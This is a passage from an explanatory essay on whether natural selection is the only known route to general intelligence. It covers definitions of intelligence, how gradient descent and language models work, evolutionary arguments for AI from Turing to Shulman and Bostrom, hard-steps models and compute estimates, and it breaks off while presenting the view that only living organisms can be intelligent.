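# Is Biological Evolution the Only Known Route to General Intelligence?

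## What the question asks

General intelligence is the ability to learn and to solve many kinds of problems, including unfamiliar ones, as humans do. Until recently, humans were the only clear case of it, and humans are a product of natural selection, the process by which inherited traits spread when their bearers leave more offspring. Biological evolution was therefore the only known route to general intelligence, meaning the only process known to produce it from something that lacks it. Large language models, computer programs that engineers train on enormous amounts of text, have put that in doubt. Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that OpenAI said artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is general intelligence in a machine, may have arrived or become imminent with the release of its Astra model on September 3, 2026. Other researchers disagree, partly over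 what the words mean.

### General intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives a widely cited definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that perceives and acts, and an environment is whatever it has to deal with, such as a chessboard or a forest. The wide range makes the intelligence general, which rules out a pocket calculator because it beats any human at arithmetic but can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter built the definition from features shared by ten definitions by psychologists. Those definitions treat intelligence as a property of an individual dealing with an outside situation. They tie it to success, which implies a goal, and they stress learning and adapting, which implies that the individual does not fully know the situation in advance. Legg and Hutter then turned their own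 definition into a mathematical measure.

A looser definition compares a system with humans. Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, describes AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do" (quoted in Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*). *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a more specific standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

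Goldfeder and colleagues argue that all such definitions overstate how general human intelligence is. They say humans are good at the tasks that mattered for survival and cannot perceive their own blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, plays badly compared with ordinary chess software. This is a fair objection to the word "general", but human breadth is still real, and the question is about its origin.

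None of these definitions mentions brains or ancestry. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as an effect, whatever capacities cause it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and likewise focuses on what a system can accomplish with each rather than how. This neutrality matters because a definition that required neurons or parents would rule out machines before anyone had examined one.

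The definitions differ more over whether intelligence means being able to learn or being able to do things. A young child, for example, learns fast but can do little. Legg and Hutter favor learning, arguing that solving a hard problem immediately may show only prior experience. The working definition at the top of this section requires both.

(Psychologists also use "general intelligence" for what Charles Spearman called *g*, the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on the others. That is a statistic about differences between people, and a separate matter.)

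### Natural selection

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out:

- **Variation.** Individuals in a population differ in body and behaviour.
- **Unequal reproduction.** Some variants survive and reproduce at higher rates than others.
- **Inheritance.** Offspring tend to resemble their parents in the traits that make this difference.

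One of Darwin's examples was a population of wolves in which those with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and so leave more young. Suppose that one wolf in ten has long legs, that pups always have their parents' legs, and that long-legged wolves each leave 1.2 surviving pups for every one that a short-legged wolf leaves. The ratio of long-legged to short-legged wolves then grows by a fifth each generation. About half the wolves have long legs after 12 generations, and about nine in ten do after 24. Over many rounds, as new variations appear, the same process can turn a light-sensitive patch of skin into an eye.

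The philosopher Samir Okasha pointed out that a population can meet Lewontin's conditions and still not change, for instance if the parents with the most offspring are the ones whose offspring resemble them least. But the conditions capture the core of evolution by natural selection, and they do not require genes, cells or even life. A computer procedure that copies, varies and selects candidate programs can also meet them. Such a procedure is called artificial evolution, and it uses a score in place of the number of offspring.

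In biology, fitness means an organism's expected number of offspring, which is very different from intelligence. Legg and Hutter remark that if intelligence were measured by number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Selection favoured intelligence in our ancestors only so far as it helped them reproduce.

Human intelligence depends on learning as well as evolution. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (Hannun, 2021) distinguishes what a species accumulates over generations and passes on through its genome from what an individual learns in one lifetime. A person who can do algebra needed both a brain that took nearly four billion years to evolve and some years of school.

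### Neural networks and gradient descent

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on brain cells. Each unit holds a number, and each connection has a strength, called its weight. Numbers enter at one end, pass through layers of units and come out at the other end as an answer.

*Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a toy network that sorts pictures of animals. For one picture, the unit for paws has a value of 0.17, the unit for a head of hair 0.76 and the unit for two legs 0.98. The weights from these units to the answer "human" are 0.2, 10 and 12.7. Multiplying each value by its weight and adding the results gives "human" a score of about 20. The weights to "dog" are 18, 0.05 and 0.05, which give a score of about 3, so the network answers "human". The units are labelled only for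 teaching, since nobody assigns a unit to paws or legs in a real network. Training sets the weights, and people may afterwards recognise some of the resulting patterns as features.

Gradient descent, the usual way to set the weights, changes every weight a little in the direction that most reduces the error. For example, a network might have one input and one weight, and multiply them to get its output. If the input is 2 and the weight starts at 3, the output is 6. If the correct output is 10, the network's output is 4 too low. *An introduction to Neural Networks for Physicists* (2025) uses a common measure of error, the square of the difference, which is 16 here.

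Now nudge the weight. At 3.01 the output is 6.02 and the error falls to about 15.84. That is a drop of 0.16 for a rise of 0.01, or 16 for every unit of weight. This rate of change is the gradient, and its value is −16, negative because the error falls as the weight rises. *Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm* (2026) gives the rule for the update:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

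The learning rate is a small number that the engineer chooses. At 0.05, the new weight is 3 − 0.05 × (−16) = 3.8. The output rises to 7.6 and the error drops from 16 to 5.76. A second step takes the weight to 4.28 and the error to about 2.07, and further steps bring the weight closer to 5, where the error is zero. A learning rate that is too large can increase the error instead. At 0.5, the first step would move the weight to 11 and raise the error to 144.

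In a large network, training applies the same rule to billions of weights at once. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the gradient for each weight depends on the current values of all the others, so the best setting for one weight keeps shifting as the rest change. This is one reason engineers can write the training rule on a single line and still have trouble explaining the resulting network.

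### Large language models

A large language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict text and then train further on tasks. The text comes mostly from the web, with books, academic papers and computer code added. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes Dolma, an openly published collection of three trillion tokens. About 85% of them come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages.

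In the first stage, pre-training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns each token in a vocabulary of 50,000 to 200,000 a probability of coming next. If it gave a low probability to the token that actually came next, the error is large, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the error. *RLP* (2025) describes next-token prediction as the standard pre-training objective. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

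Learning to predict text may produce general abilities because text covers nearly every subject. Accurately predicting the words after "the capital of Australia is" requires some knowledge of geography, and accurately predicting the last line of a proof requires some mathematics.

In post-training, the next stage, developers usually train the network on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards results instead of supplying the right answers. The network produces attempts, something scores them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from human judgements of which answers are better or, for mathematics and programming, from an automatic check such as running the code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training, and to letting models compute for longer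 and write out intermediate steps before they answer.

Pre-training fits the network to what people have written. Reinforcement learning with an automatic check can then reward a solution that nobody wrote down, although it starts from a network that human text has already shaped.

### Four questions in one

With these terms in hand, "Is biological evolution the only known route to general intelligence?" comes apart into four questions.

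*Has anything besides evolution produced general intelligence?* This is a question of historical fact, and the answer can change from one year to the next. In 2021 Hannun wrote that nature was the only system to have developed human-like intelligence, and that any lesson from it rested on a sample of one. Since then, Johnson reports, four scholars at the University of California San Diego have argued that current language models already have general intelligence, though others disagree.

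*Could anything other than evolution produce general intelligence?* The answer is yes if something else already has. Otherwise the question remains open, because a method that nobody has tried or finished may still work.

*If a machine has general intelligence, did it get there independently of evolved minds?* People designed the language model's network, chose its training tasks and wrote the text it learned from. One can accept that the model is generally intelligent and still attribute its intelligence to evolution, which produced the minds of the people who made it.

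*Does the material matter?* Substrate independence is the claim that intelligence depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. If the claim is false and intelligence needs living tissue, no program on a chip is intelligent, however well it performs. Even then, evolution would not be the only possible route, because someone might one day build living tissue to a design that natural selection never produced.

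The word "route" is also ambiguous. In its plainest sense, a route is a process, such as natural selection or gradient descent. But people also use the word for a material, such as cells or silicon, or for a source of information, such as the trials of many ancestors or the contents of a library. The answer depends on which meaning is used, as three cases show, the last two of them hypothetical.

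| Is it separate from the evolutionary route? | By process | By material | By source of information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A large language model | Yes | Yes | Mostly not: human text, plus rewards from automatic checks |
| Networks from artificial evolution in a simulated world, with no human text | No, it is selection again | Yes | Yes |
| A human brain copied cell by cell in a laboratory | Yes | No | No |

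People who call language models a new route are usually thinking of the process and the material, while those who call them an extension of evolution are thinking of the information, so both can be right. The processes are also harder to compare than the table makes it look, because Hannun classes gradient-trained networks with lifetime learning and compares evolution to the way researchers keep some network designs and drop others.

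Most answers to the four questions fall under one of four views:

- Evolution is the one proven route to general intelligence, and its success shows that other routes are possible.
- Only living organisms can be generally intelligent, so a trained machine does not qualify, whatever it can do.
- Machine learning is already a second route, because today's language models have general intelligence and natural selection did not build them.
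- Machine intelligence is derived from evolved minds, above all through the text they wrote, and so it extends evolution's route and does not add another.

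## The view that evolution is the one proven route and shows that others are possible

Natural selection involves no planning or understanding, yet it produced people who can do algebra. Holders of this view treat that as an existence proof, a single example showing that something is possible. They reason that if an unplanned physical process has produced general intelligence once, then physical processes can produce it, and engineers, who plan and understand some of what they make, should be able to build it too.

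One example is enough to establish that other routes to general intelligence are possible. It gives much weaker support to the claims that finding one will be fairly easy or will happen soon, and most of the debate has been about those claims.

### From Turing's child machine to Clune's algorithms

The mathematician Alan Turing compared building machines with evolution in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. The paper introduced the imitation game, a test of whether a machine can pass for a person in written conversation. Turing (1950) estimated that about sixty programmers could write a program able to play the game if they worked steadily for fifty years and threw nothing away. He wanted a quicker method and proposed a "child machine", a simple program with little built in that would then be educated.

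Nobody could expect to get the child machine right at the first attempt. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing matched the parts of this procedure to evolution:

- The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material.
- Changes to the child machine correspond to mutations.
- The experimenter's judgment corresponds to natural selection.

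Turing hoped an experimenter would be faster than evolution. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an intelligent experimenter can speed it up. If they trace the cause of a weakness, they can also think of a change that might fix it, whereas natural selection depends on random mutations.

Educating the machine was a separate job. Rewards and punishments could do some of it, but a pupil learns at most one yes or no from each. Turing remarked that a child who had to discover the poem "Casabianca" by a game of Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no", would end up very sore. The machine would therefore also need instructions in some language. Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for thinking that machines would succeed.

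The roboticist Hans Moravec was more confident. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978) compared intelligence with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and aircraft far surpassed these animals within a few decades of the first successes. The analogy rests on the principle that if nature has evolved something, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly difficult.

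Moravec's reason was that engineers can shorten the search for a working design as evolution did, by building in stages. Suppose a device has twelve parts and each part can take ten forms. Trying every combination takes a trillion trials. Designing four subassemblies of three parts each takes only 4 × 1,000 = 4,000 trials, plus the work of joining them, though the result will probably be less efficient than the best of the trillion. Evolution worked in stages like this, from proteins to cells to organs to animals.

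Moravec also stated the principle in negative form, that if our technology cannot build a device, we should not expect to find it in the living world. Taken literally, this was false in 1978, when nobody could build a living cell from scratch. The principle must therefore be about what technology will eventually be able to build, which is the point in dispute.

Moravec thought AI lacked computing power. He estimated that existing machines were 100,000 to a million times too slow to match human vision and hearing, and wrote that "with enough power anything will fly". He expected engineers to be able to close the gap in ten years and thought human equivalence might follow in the next decade, which was far too optimistic. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) had already objected that even a billion times more processing power might not be enough with the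 ideas then available. It was a reply to a Moravec paper on the same theme and comes from the computer files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy.

The flight analogy works better as a reply to the argument that intelligence must be hard to design because it took so long to evolve. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* describes an imaginary sceptic before the age of aeroplanes, who points out that evolution needed billions of generations of billions of individuals to produce birds. The sceptic suggests that engineers might also have to evolve their flying machines, adjusting the blueprints after each generation of crashes. Engineers managed to build aeroplanes without doing this. A long evolutionary history therefore does not prove that something is hard to design, although one case cannot show that the same will be true of intelligence.

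The philosopher David Chalmers reduced the reasoning to two premises. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "before long" for "within centuries":

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.

It follows that there will be AI before long, unless a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it. The second premise is based on the same idea as Turing's, that evolution produced intelligence without using intelligence or forethought, so people who use theirs should produce it much faster.

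Chalmers notes that someone could resist the argument by claiming that evolution had supernatural help, depended on a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or needed an enormous amount of luck. To meet these objections, Chalmers inserts the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" after "human-level intelligence" in both premises. This makes the second premise harder to deny, but the objections now apply to the first. Someone who thinks that human intelligence was an extreme fluke, for example, will deny that evolution produced it nonmiraculously. The rewording makes it easier to see which premise is in dispute, but doesn't settle the dispute. Chalmers was also cautious about dates, and in 2010 would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

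Two computer scientists drew the more practical lesson that AI researchers should copy evolution. Kenneth Stanley, who works on neuroevolution (artificial evolution applied to neural networks), wrote in 2017 for the technology publisher O'Reilly that the evolution of brains is the only process known to have produced strong intelligence. Because brains did evolve, he called neuroevolution "the only branch of AI with an actual proof of concept".

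Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, built a research programme on the same idea. Most researchers, Clune observed, follow a "manual" path. They invent the building blocks of intelligence one at a time, such as better kinds of memory or attention, and assume that somebody will one day assemble dozens or hundreds of them into a working mind. Clune's alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, a process that starts simple and produces general AI by itself. It would have three jobs:

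- searching for good network designs
- learning the learning rules themselves
- inventing the training environments, in an order suited to what the learner can already do

Clune gives two reasons for taking this path. The first is that learned solutions have tended to replace hand-made ones in machine learning. Computer vision researchers, for instance, first programmed their systems by hand, then combined hand-made detectors for edges and textures with learning, and after about 2012 let networks learn everything. The second is that an intelligence-generating algorithm is "the only approach that we are certain can work", because one has already worked on Earth.

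Evolution has been proven to produce general intelligence only in the form of natural selection acting on a whole planet for billions of years. Stanley's programs and Clune's algorithms are abstractions of that process, small enough to run on a computer, and nobody knows in advance whether an abstraction has kept the parts that mattered. Clune acknowledges this, calling the computation that natural evolution required "unfathomable" and treating the search for a version that needs less computation as an open scientific question. Clune thought, with high uncertainty, that an AI-generating algorithm was somewhat more likely than the manual path to reach general AI first. Large language models, which later came to dominate the field, fit neither description well, since people design the network and the training while gradient descent produces the abilities.

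### Two arguments that share a premise

Does evolution's success show that the problem of intelligence is tractable, or that rerunning evolution would solve it? Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate these two arguments. They call one the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then producing it is not hard for evolutionary processes.
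3. If it is not hard for evolution, then engineers will not find it extremely difficult to build a machine with human-level intelligence.
4. If engineers do not find it extremely difficult, they will probably succeed before too long.

The conclusion is that engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long, by whatever method.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms has the same first two premises, but the rest is replaced with a claim about computers. The claim is that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, within a practical amount of time, as much selection as our ancestors went through, and that artificial evolution on those computers will then produce human-level intelligence.

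The argument from problem difficulty depends on its third premise, that engineers will find manageable what evolution found manageable. The growth of human problem-solving skill or the cleverness of AI researchers might support this premise, but that evidence comes from engineering, not evolution. Shulman and Bostrom add that someone with enough confidence in engineers doesn't need the evolutionary argument, because they would expect engineers to solve even problems that evolution could not.

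The argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on an enormous amount of computing, which one can try to estimate, rather than on that kind of faith.

Both arguments need the second premise, which assumes more than it seems to. "Not hard" here means that evolution produces intelligence fairly reliably on planets like Earth. If intelligence evolves on only one such planet in a trillion, a faithful rerun of Earth's history would almost certainly fail to produce it, and a programmer would have to simulate a vast number of planets to have a good chance of one success.

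### What people can infer from their own existence

Everyone who asks whether intelligence evolves easily belongs to a species in which it did evolve. *Observer selection effects* lists strokes of luck that we may have needed, such as an unusually stable star, a moon that steadied the planet and an unlikely chemical event that produced cells. Every intelligent species would find such luck in its own past, however rare intelligent species are. This is an observation selection effect, a distortion in evidence that arises when only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

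Shulman and Bostrom support this point with two scenarios. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life develop intelligence. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life develops it. Intelligent beings in either scenario would find that evolution produced their ancestors, so human evolution alone does not establish the second premise.

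Philosophers disagree about whether our own existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily, and two rules for reasoning about one's own existence give opposite answers. Suppose a galaxy has 1,000 planets with life. Intelligence evolves on 100 of them under the hypothesis Easy, and on one under the hypothesis Hard. All the planets with intelligence have equal populations, and you start by giving each hypothesis a 50% probability.

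Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in some reference class, such as all intelligent beings. Whether Easy or Hard is true, every intelligent being lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. You were certain to find yourself on such a planet, so you stay at 50%.

Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence also favours hypotheses with more observers. Easy has a hundred times as many observers as Hard, so the odds become 100 to 1 and the probability of Easy rises to 100/101, about 99%.

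Your existence did not guarantee that clever animals would also evolve outside your own line of ancestry. Suppose they would appear on 80% of inhabited worlds like yours if Easy is true, and on 8% if Hard is true. Finding them on your planet is then ten times as likely on Easy as on Hard, so both rules multiply the odds for Easy by ten when you do find them.

| Probability of Easy | Self-Sampling | Self-Indication |
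| --- | --- | --- |
| Before considering your existence | 50% | 50% |
| After considering your existence | 50% | 99% |
| After also finding clever animals elsewhere | 91% | 99.9% |

So anyone who accepts the Self-Indication Assumption can believe the second premise with almost no evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom give an extreme example, in which the hard scenario puts the odds of intelligence evolving at 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Someone who accepts the assumption should then bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve, even if all the other evidence made the hard scenario a trillion trillion times likelier. The assumption also turns any small probability that the universe holds infinitely many people like us into a certainty. Some will find these conclusions too strong to draw from the fact that we exist.

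The Self-Sampling Assumption has its own difficulty, because its answer can depend on the choice of reference class. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. If the reference class is everybody, the probability of heads becomes 100/101, because those rooms hold everyone created on heads but only 1% of the people created on tails. If the class contains only people who have learned that they are in the first ten rooms, the probability stays at one half. Similarly, for planets, a reference class that included every animal would favour Easy, because on that hypothesis a larger share of all animals are intelligent observers.

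Neither rule is generally accepted. For anyone who does not accept the Self-Indication Assumption, the case for the second premise rests on two kinds of evidence from Earth's history: the separate evolution of intelligence in other animals and the timing of our own arrival.

### Clever animals on distant branches

A selection effect can guarantee only that intelligence evolved once, in our own ancestors. Convergent evolution, in which unrelated lineages separately evolve a similar trait, therefore counts as evidence despite the objection.

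The octopus is the case most distantly related to humans. Shulman and Bostrom date the last common ancestor of the two to at least 560 million years ago and describe it as a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses went on to evolve large nervous systems, memory, visual communication and tool use. Moravec recounts a film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a fishbowl sealed with a cork. The octopus probes the bowl and retreats to its lair several times. On its last trip it goes straight to the bowl, wraps three tentacles around it and one around the cork, and pulls.

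Crows and humans last shared an ancestor about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves and use deception to protect their hidden food from thieves. Moravec pointed out that mammals seem to use the cerebral cortex for difficult kinds of learning, while birds seem to use other regions of the forebrain. He took this as a sign that the abilities evolved separately. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and have some sense of number.

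These cases count against any theory that learning, memory and tool use were the main obstacle to intelligence. Starting from a primitive nervous system, evolution produced them repeatedly within half a billion years on Earth. Ruling out some of the ways in which intelligence could have been hard to evolve should lower our overall confidence that it was hard.

But Shulman and Bostrom see three gaps in the evidence. First, an octopus brain may work on principles that don't extend to human-level thought, just as a chess program can beat any human at chess without being a step towards anything else. Second, the separate lineages share a common ancestor. Eyes evolved many times, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which that ancestor already had. Something equally lucky in its neurons might have made all the later brains possible. Third, only our lineage has reached human-level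 intelligence, so getting from a crow's intelligence to a person's could still require an improbable step.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) argue in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* that this last gap may be smaller than people assume. They report that anthropologists struggle to find any single trait behind human technology that other animals lack entirely. Tool use, social learning, communication and a sense of self all occur in other animals to a lesser degree. They also suggest that human-like intelligence may have begun to evolve several times among our close relatives, with one lineage driving the others extinct. If so, the survival of only one such lineage would not show that human-like intelligence is unlikely to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar point, that the first species to reach human-level intelligence tends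 to occupy the niche and prevent a second from appearing.

That explanation makes our solitude uninformative. It does not turn it into evidence that the final step was easy.

### The timing of our arrival

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter drew a pessimistic conclusion from two numbers. Humans appeared when the Earth was roughly 5 billion years old, and Carter took the time available for life to be the Sun's main lifetime, about 10 billion years. He found it puzzling that the two were so close, because he assumed that the speed of evolution has nothing to do with how long a star burns.

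Carter considered how long intelligence would take to evolve on average if nothing cut the process short. If the average were much less than 10 billion years, we should probably have found ourselves on a younger Earth. An average of about 10 billion years would be a coincidence. If it were far more than 10 billion years, almost every planet would run out of time before its star failed, and the few where intelligence did evolve would tend to produce it late. That matches what we see, so Carter concluded that intelligence is very rare.

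On this account our history contains one or more hard steps, which Carter later defined in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) as essential steps that are unlikely to happen in the time available. If n hard steps must happen in order, the chance of completing them all by time t grows in proportion to tⁿ. Among planets that complete them, the share that finish within the first 80% of the available time is therefore 0.8ⁿ, which is 80% for one step, 41% for four, 21% for seven and about 1% for twenty.

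Estimates of Earth's habitable lifetime have since fallen to between 5 and 6 billion years, so humans arrived about 80% of the way through. That would be suspiciously early if evolution had needed twenty hard steps to produce us, and it rules out hundreds. If intelligence was hard to evolve, the difficulty lay in a handful of steps rather than a long series of lucky accidents.

Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives a formula for when the steps should fall. On the successful planets, with a habitable lifetime T, the average time of step number m is:

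m × T ÷ (n + 1)

The formula spaces the steps evenly and puts the last of four at 4/5 of the habitable lifetime, which is when humans appeared. Watson then allows for delays, such as the roughly half a billion years between the evolution of oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the buildup of oxygen in the air. With 1.5 billion years of such delays in a habitable lifetime of 5.7 billion, the best fit falls from four steps to between two and three. Watson's candidates for the steps are oxygen-producing photosynthesis, the complex cells that make up animals and plants and, most recently, the human combination of abilities.

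The timing of life on Earth can rule out a hundred hard steps, but it cannot show how hard any one step was, even if the odds were one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, explained why with the example of a lock-picker who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. Some of the locks would take far longer than an hour on average. If you hear only about the successes, all the hard locks seem to have taken about the same time, a fraction of an hour each. Shulman and Bostrom add that a lock with an average time of a million years would look no different.

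The implications for AI depend heavily on which evolutionary steps were hard. If they were steps such as the origin of photosynthesis or complex cells, engineers can skip them, because computers need neither. A hard step in the evolution of brains would be more of a problem. The model puts four steps more than a billion years apart on average, so it is extremely unlikely that two occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, though one could have. Carter's original candidates included a final breakthrough in cerebral development. Watson also counts the origin of humans, because nothing obvious prevented a technological species from arising at any time in the past 500 million years.

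Mills and colleagues think there may have been no hard steps. A step that seems to have happened once may have happened several times, with the other lineages dying out and leaving no trace. Or the first occurrence may have prevented later ones, as an established species can keep newcomers out.

Mills and colleagues explain our late arrival by changes in the Earth itself. Judging by the highest human settlements, people cannot live permanently where the air has less than about 53 to 59% of today's oxygen. Oxygen did not stay reliably above that level until around 400 million years ago, so the Earth has been fit for humans for only the last 9% of its history. On this view, each step came soon after conditions allowed it, and Carter was wrong to assume that nothing could have delayed us. Mills and colleagues offer this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and do not claim to have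 refuted it.

Their alternative would greatly strengthen the second premise of the evolutionary argument, but it explains the early steps better than the last one. Oxygen can explain why there were no humans a billion years ago, but not why none appeared during the 400 million years in which they could have breathed. Either brains needed that long to develop by ordinary evolution, or the final step was improbable, and we cannot tell which from the timing alone.

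Astronomers may be able to test whether the earlier steps in evolution were hard. Watson predicts that if photosynthesis was a hard step, they will almost certainly find no planets with an oxygen-rich atmosphere made by life. If there are no hard steps, most planets with life should develop such an atmosphere, given enough time.

### How much computing evolution used

Even if the second premise is true and evolving intelligence on a planet like Earth is not hard, the argument from evolutionary algorithms still requires computers that can do as much as evolution did.

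Shulman and Bostrom count neurons to estimate how much computing power it would take to simulate evolution. They assume the simulation can skip everything before nervous systems, since engineers building an electronic machine don't have to reinvent the chemistry of the cell. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, and if each has 100,000 neurons, like a fruit fly, together they have 10²⁴. Another factor of ten for all other animals brings the total to 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, so the simulation has to cover a billion years of evolution, and Shulman and Bostrom want it to finish within a year.

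To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, the computer must run a billion (10⁹) times faster than life, so it must handle 10²⁵ × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ neurons' worth of activity every second. The computing power this requires depends on how closely the computer imitates a neuron. Multiplying that by the number of seconds in a year, about 3 × 10⁷, gives the totals in the last column.

| How the program models a neuron | Operations per second for one neuron | Operations per second for the whole simulation | Total over the year |
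| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very abstractly | 1 | 10³⁴ | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| Simply | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| With realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| With the cell's branches in detail | 12 billion | 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The upper figure agrees with their inputs, but the lower one is a thousand times too small and should be 10³⁴. To reach 10³¹, simulating a neuron would have to take a thousandth of an operation per second, while the least demanding models they describe take about one. The error matters a little for their conclusion that a century of further progress in computing would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶ operations per second, and they expected computers to become ten times faster every 6.7 years. At that rate, computers would reach about 10³¹ operations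 per second after a century, which would just meet the printed lower figure. The corrected figure is a thousand times higher, so their conclusion still holds.

The totals are easier to compare with present-day AI. A pre-training run of 100 days on 100,000 chips, in line with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, would perform about 10²⁷ operations if every chip ran at a full speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and the largest runs use more or faster chips, so this estimate could be ten times too high or too low.

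Even the least demanding replay of evolution would then take about 300 trillion times as much computing as one of today's large training runs. The most detailed would take about 4 × 10²⁴ times as much.

An artificial version of evolution could avoid inefficiencies in the natural process. Natural selection had no goal of producing intelligence, and much of it acted on other traits, as when parasites and immune systems repeatedly adapted to each other. The same fatal mutations kept recurring. Larger brains used more energy and took longer to mature, which often outweighed their benefits, and in dangerous surroundings animals died before they could benefit from learning. An engineer could select directly for problem-solving, using tests of steadily rising difficulty. A test might also require far fewer operations than simulating an animal's whole life.

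Shulman and Bostrom could not say how much all this would reduce the computation needed to replay evolution. They wrote that the reduction might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, where each order is a factor of ten. If 10²⁷ operations were available, a reduction of 5 or 10 orders would leave even the least demanding replay infeasible, while 25 would make even the most detailed one feasible. The argument from evolutionary algorithms therefore depends on the size of this reduction, which is uncertain by twenty orders of magnitude.

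The table's estimate also covers only brains, not the bodies and surroundings in which they develop. Evolution took place in the physical world, but a programmer has to simulate an environment. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a close copy of nature would be the best training environment, but if intelligence did require physical detail down to the smallest scale, the simulation would need an infeasible amount of computation.

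Simulating only the final stretch of human evolution would take far less computation. Shulman and Bostrom put the human population before agriculture at under 10 million, with under 10¹¹ neurons each, so under 10¹⁸ neurons in all. Simulating that many neurons for the 6 million years since our ancestors split from the chimpanzees' would take about 2 × 10³² operations with the most abstract neuron model. That is still 200,000 times as many as a large training run uses, and the simulation would need an already working ape brain to start from.

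Present-day laboratories use their 10²⁷ operations for gradient descent and reinforcement learning, and have not tried to replay evolution. If the resulting language models are generally intelligent, engineers have produced general intelligence with less than a hundred-trillionth of the computing that even the least demanding replay would need. The conclusion of the argument from problem difficulty would then be true whether or not intelligence was hard to evolve. But the models also learned from text written by people, whose brains are products of evolution, so engineering cannot account for all of the reduction in computing.

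## The view that only living organisms can be generally intelligent

Several biologists and philosophers think that no amount of computing would be enough for general intelligence. If they are right, it makes no sense to estimate the amount required. In their view, a program lacks goals of its own, which every bacterium has, and more speed or data cannot supply them. They do not think bacteria are generally intelligent, only that life is necessary for general intelligence.

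Proponents of this view base it on how living things are organised. Their argument differs from the claim that intelligence needs a particular material, and from John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about whether following rules for manipulating symbols could amount to understanding.

### From staying alive to finding new uses for things

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) start their argument in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* from autopoiesis, the continual making and repair of a living system by its own processes. A cell's chemistry makes its enzymes, and the enzymes run the chemistry. The cell also makes its own membrane, which controls what enters to become new parts. A candle flame also keeps itself going, but it isn't autopoietic because it doesn't make its own wick.

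An organism must keep rebuilding itself or die, so some things are good or bad for it. Roli and colleagues see this as the origin of goals. A bacterium that swims towards sugar and away from poison is choosing what keeps it alive, and nobody gave it that task. By "choosing" they mean only that the bacterium's behaviour depends partly on its own internal organisation, not that it is conscious.

An organism's goals give meaning to its surroundings. A step is something to climb and a locked door is an obstacle, but only for a creature trying to get somewhere. The psychologist James Gibson called these opportunities and obstacles affordances. Using one affordance often reveals others or suggests new goals, so an organism's affordances keep changing.

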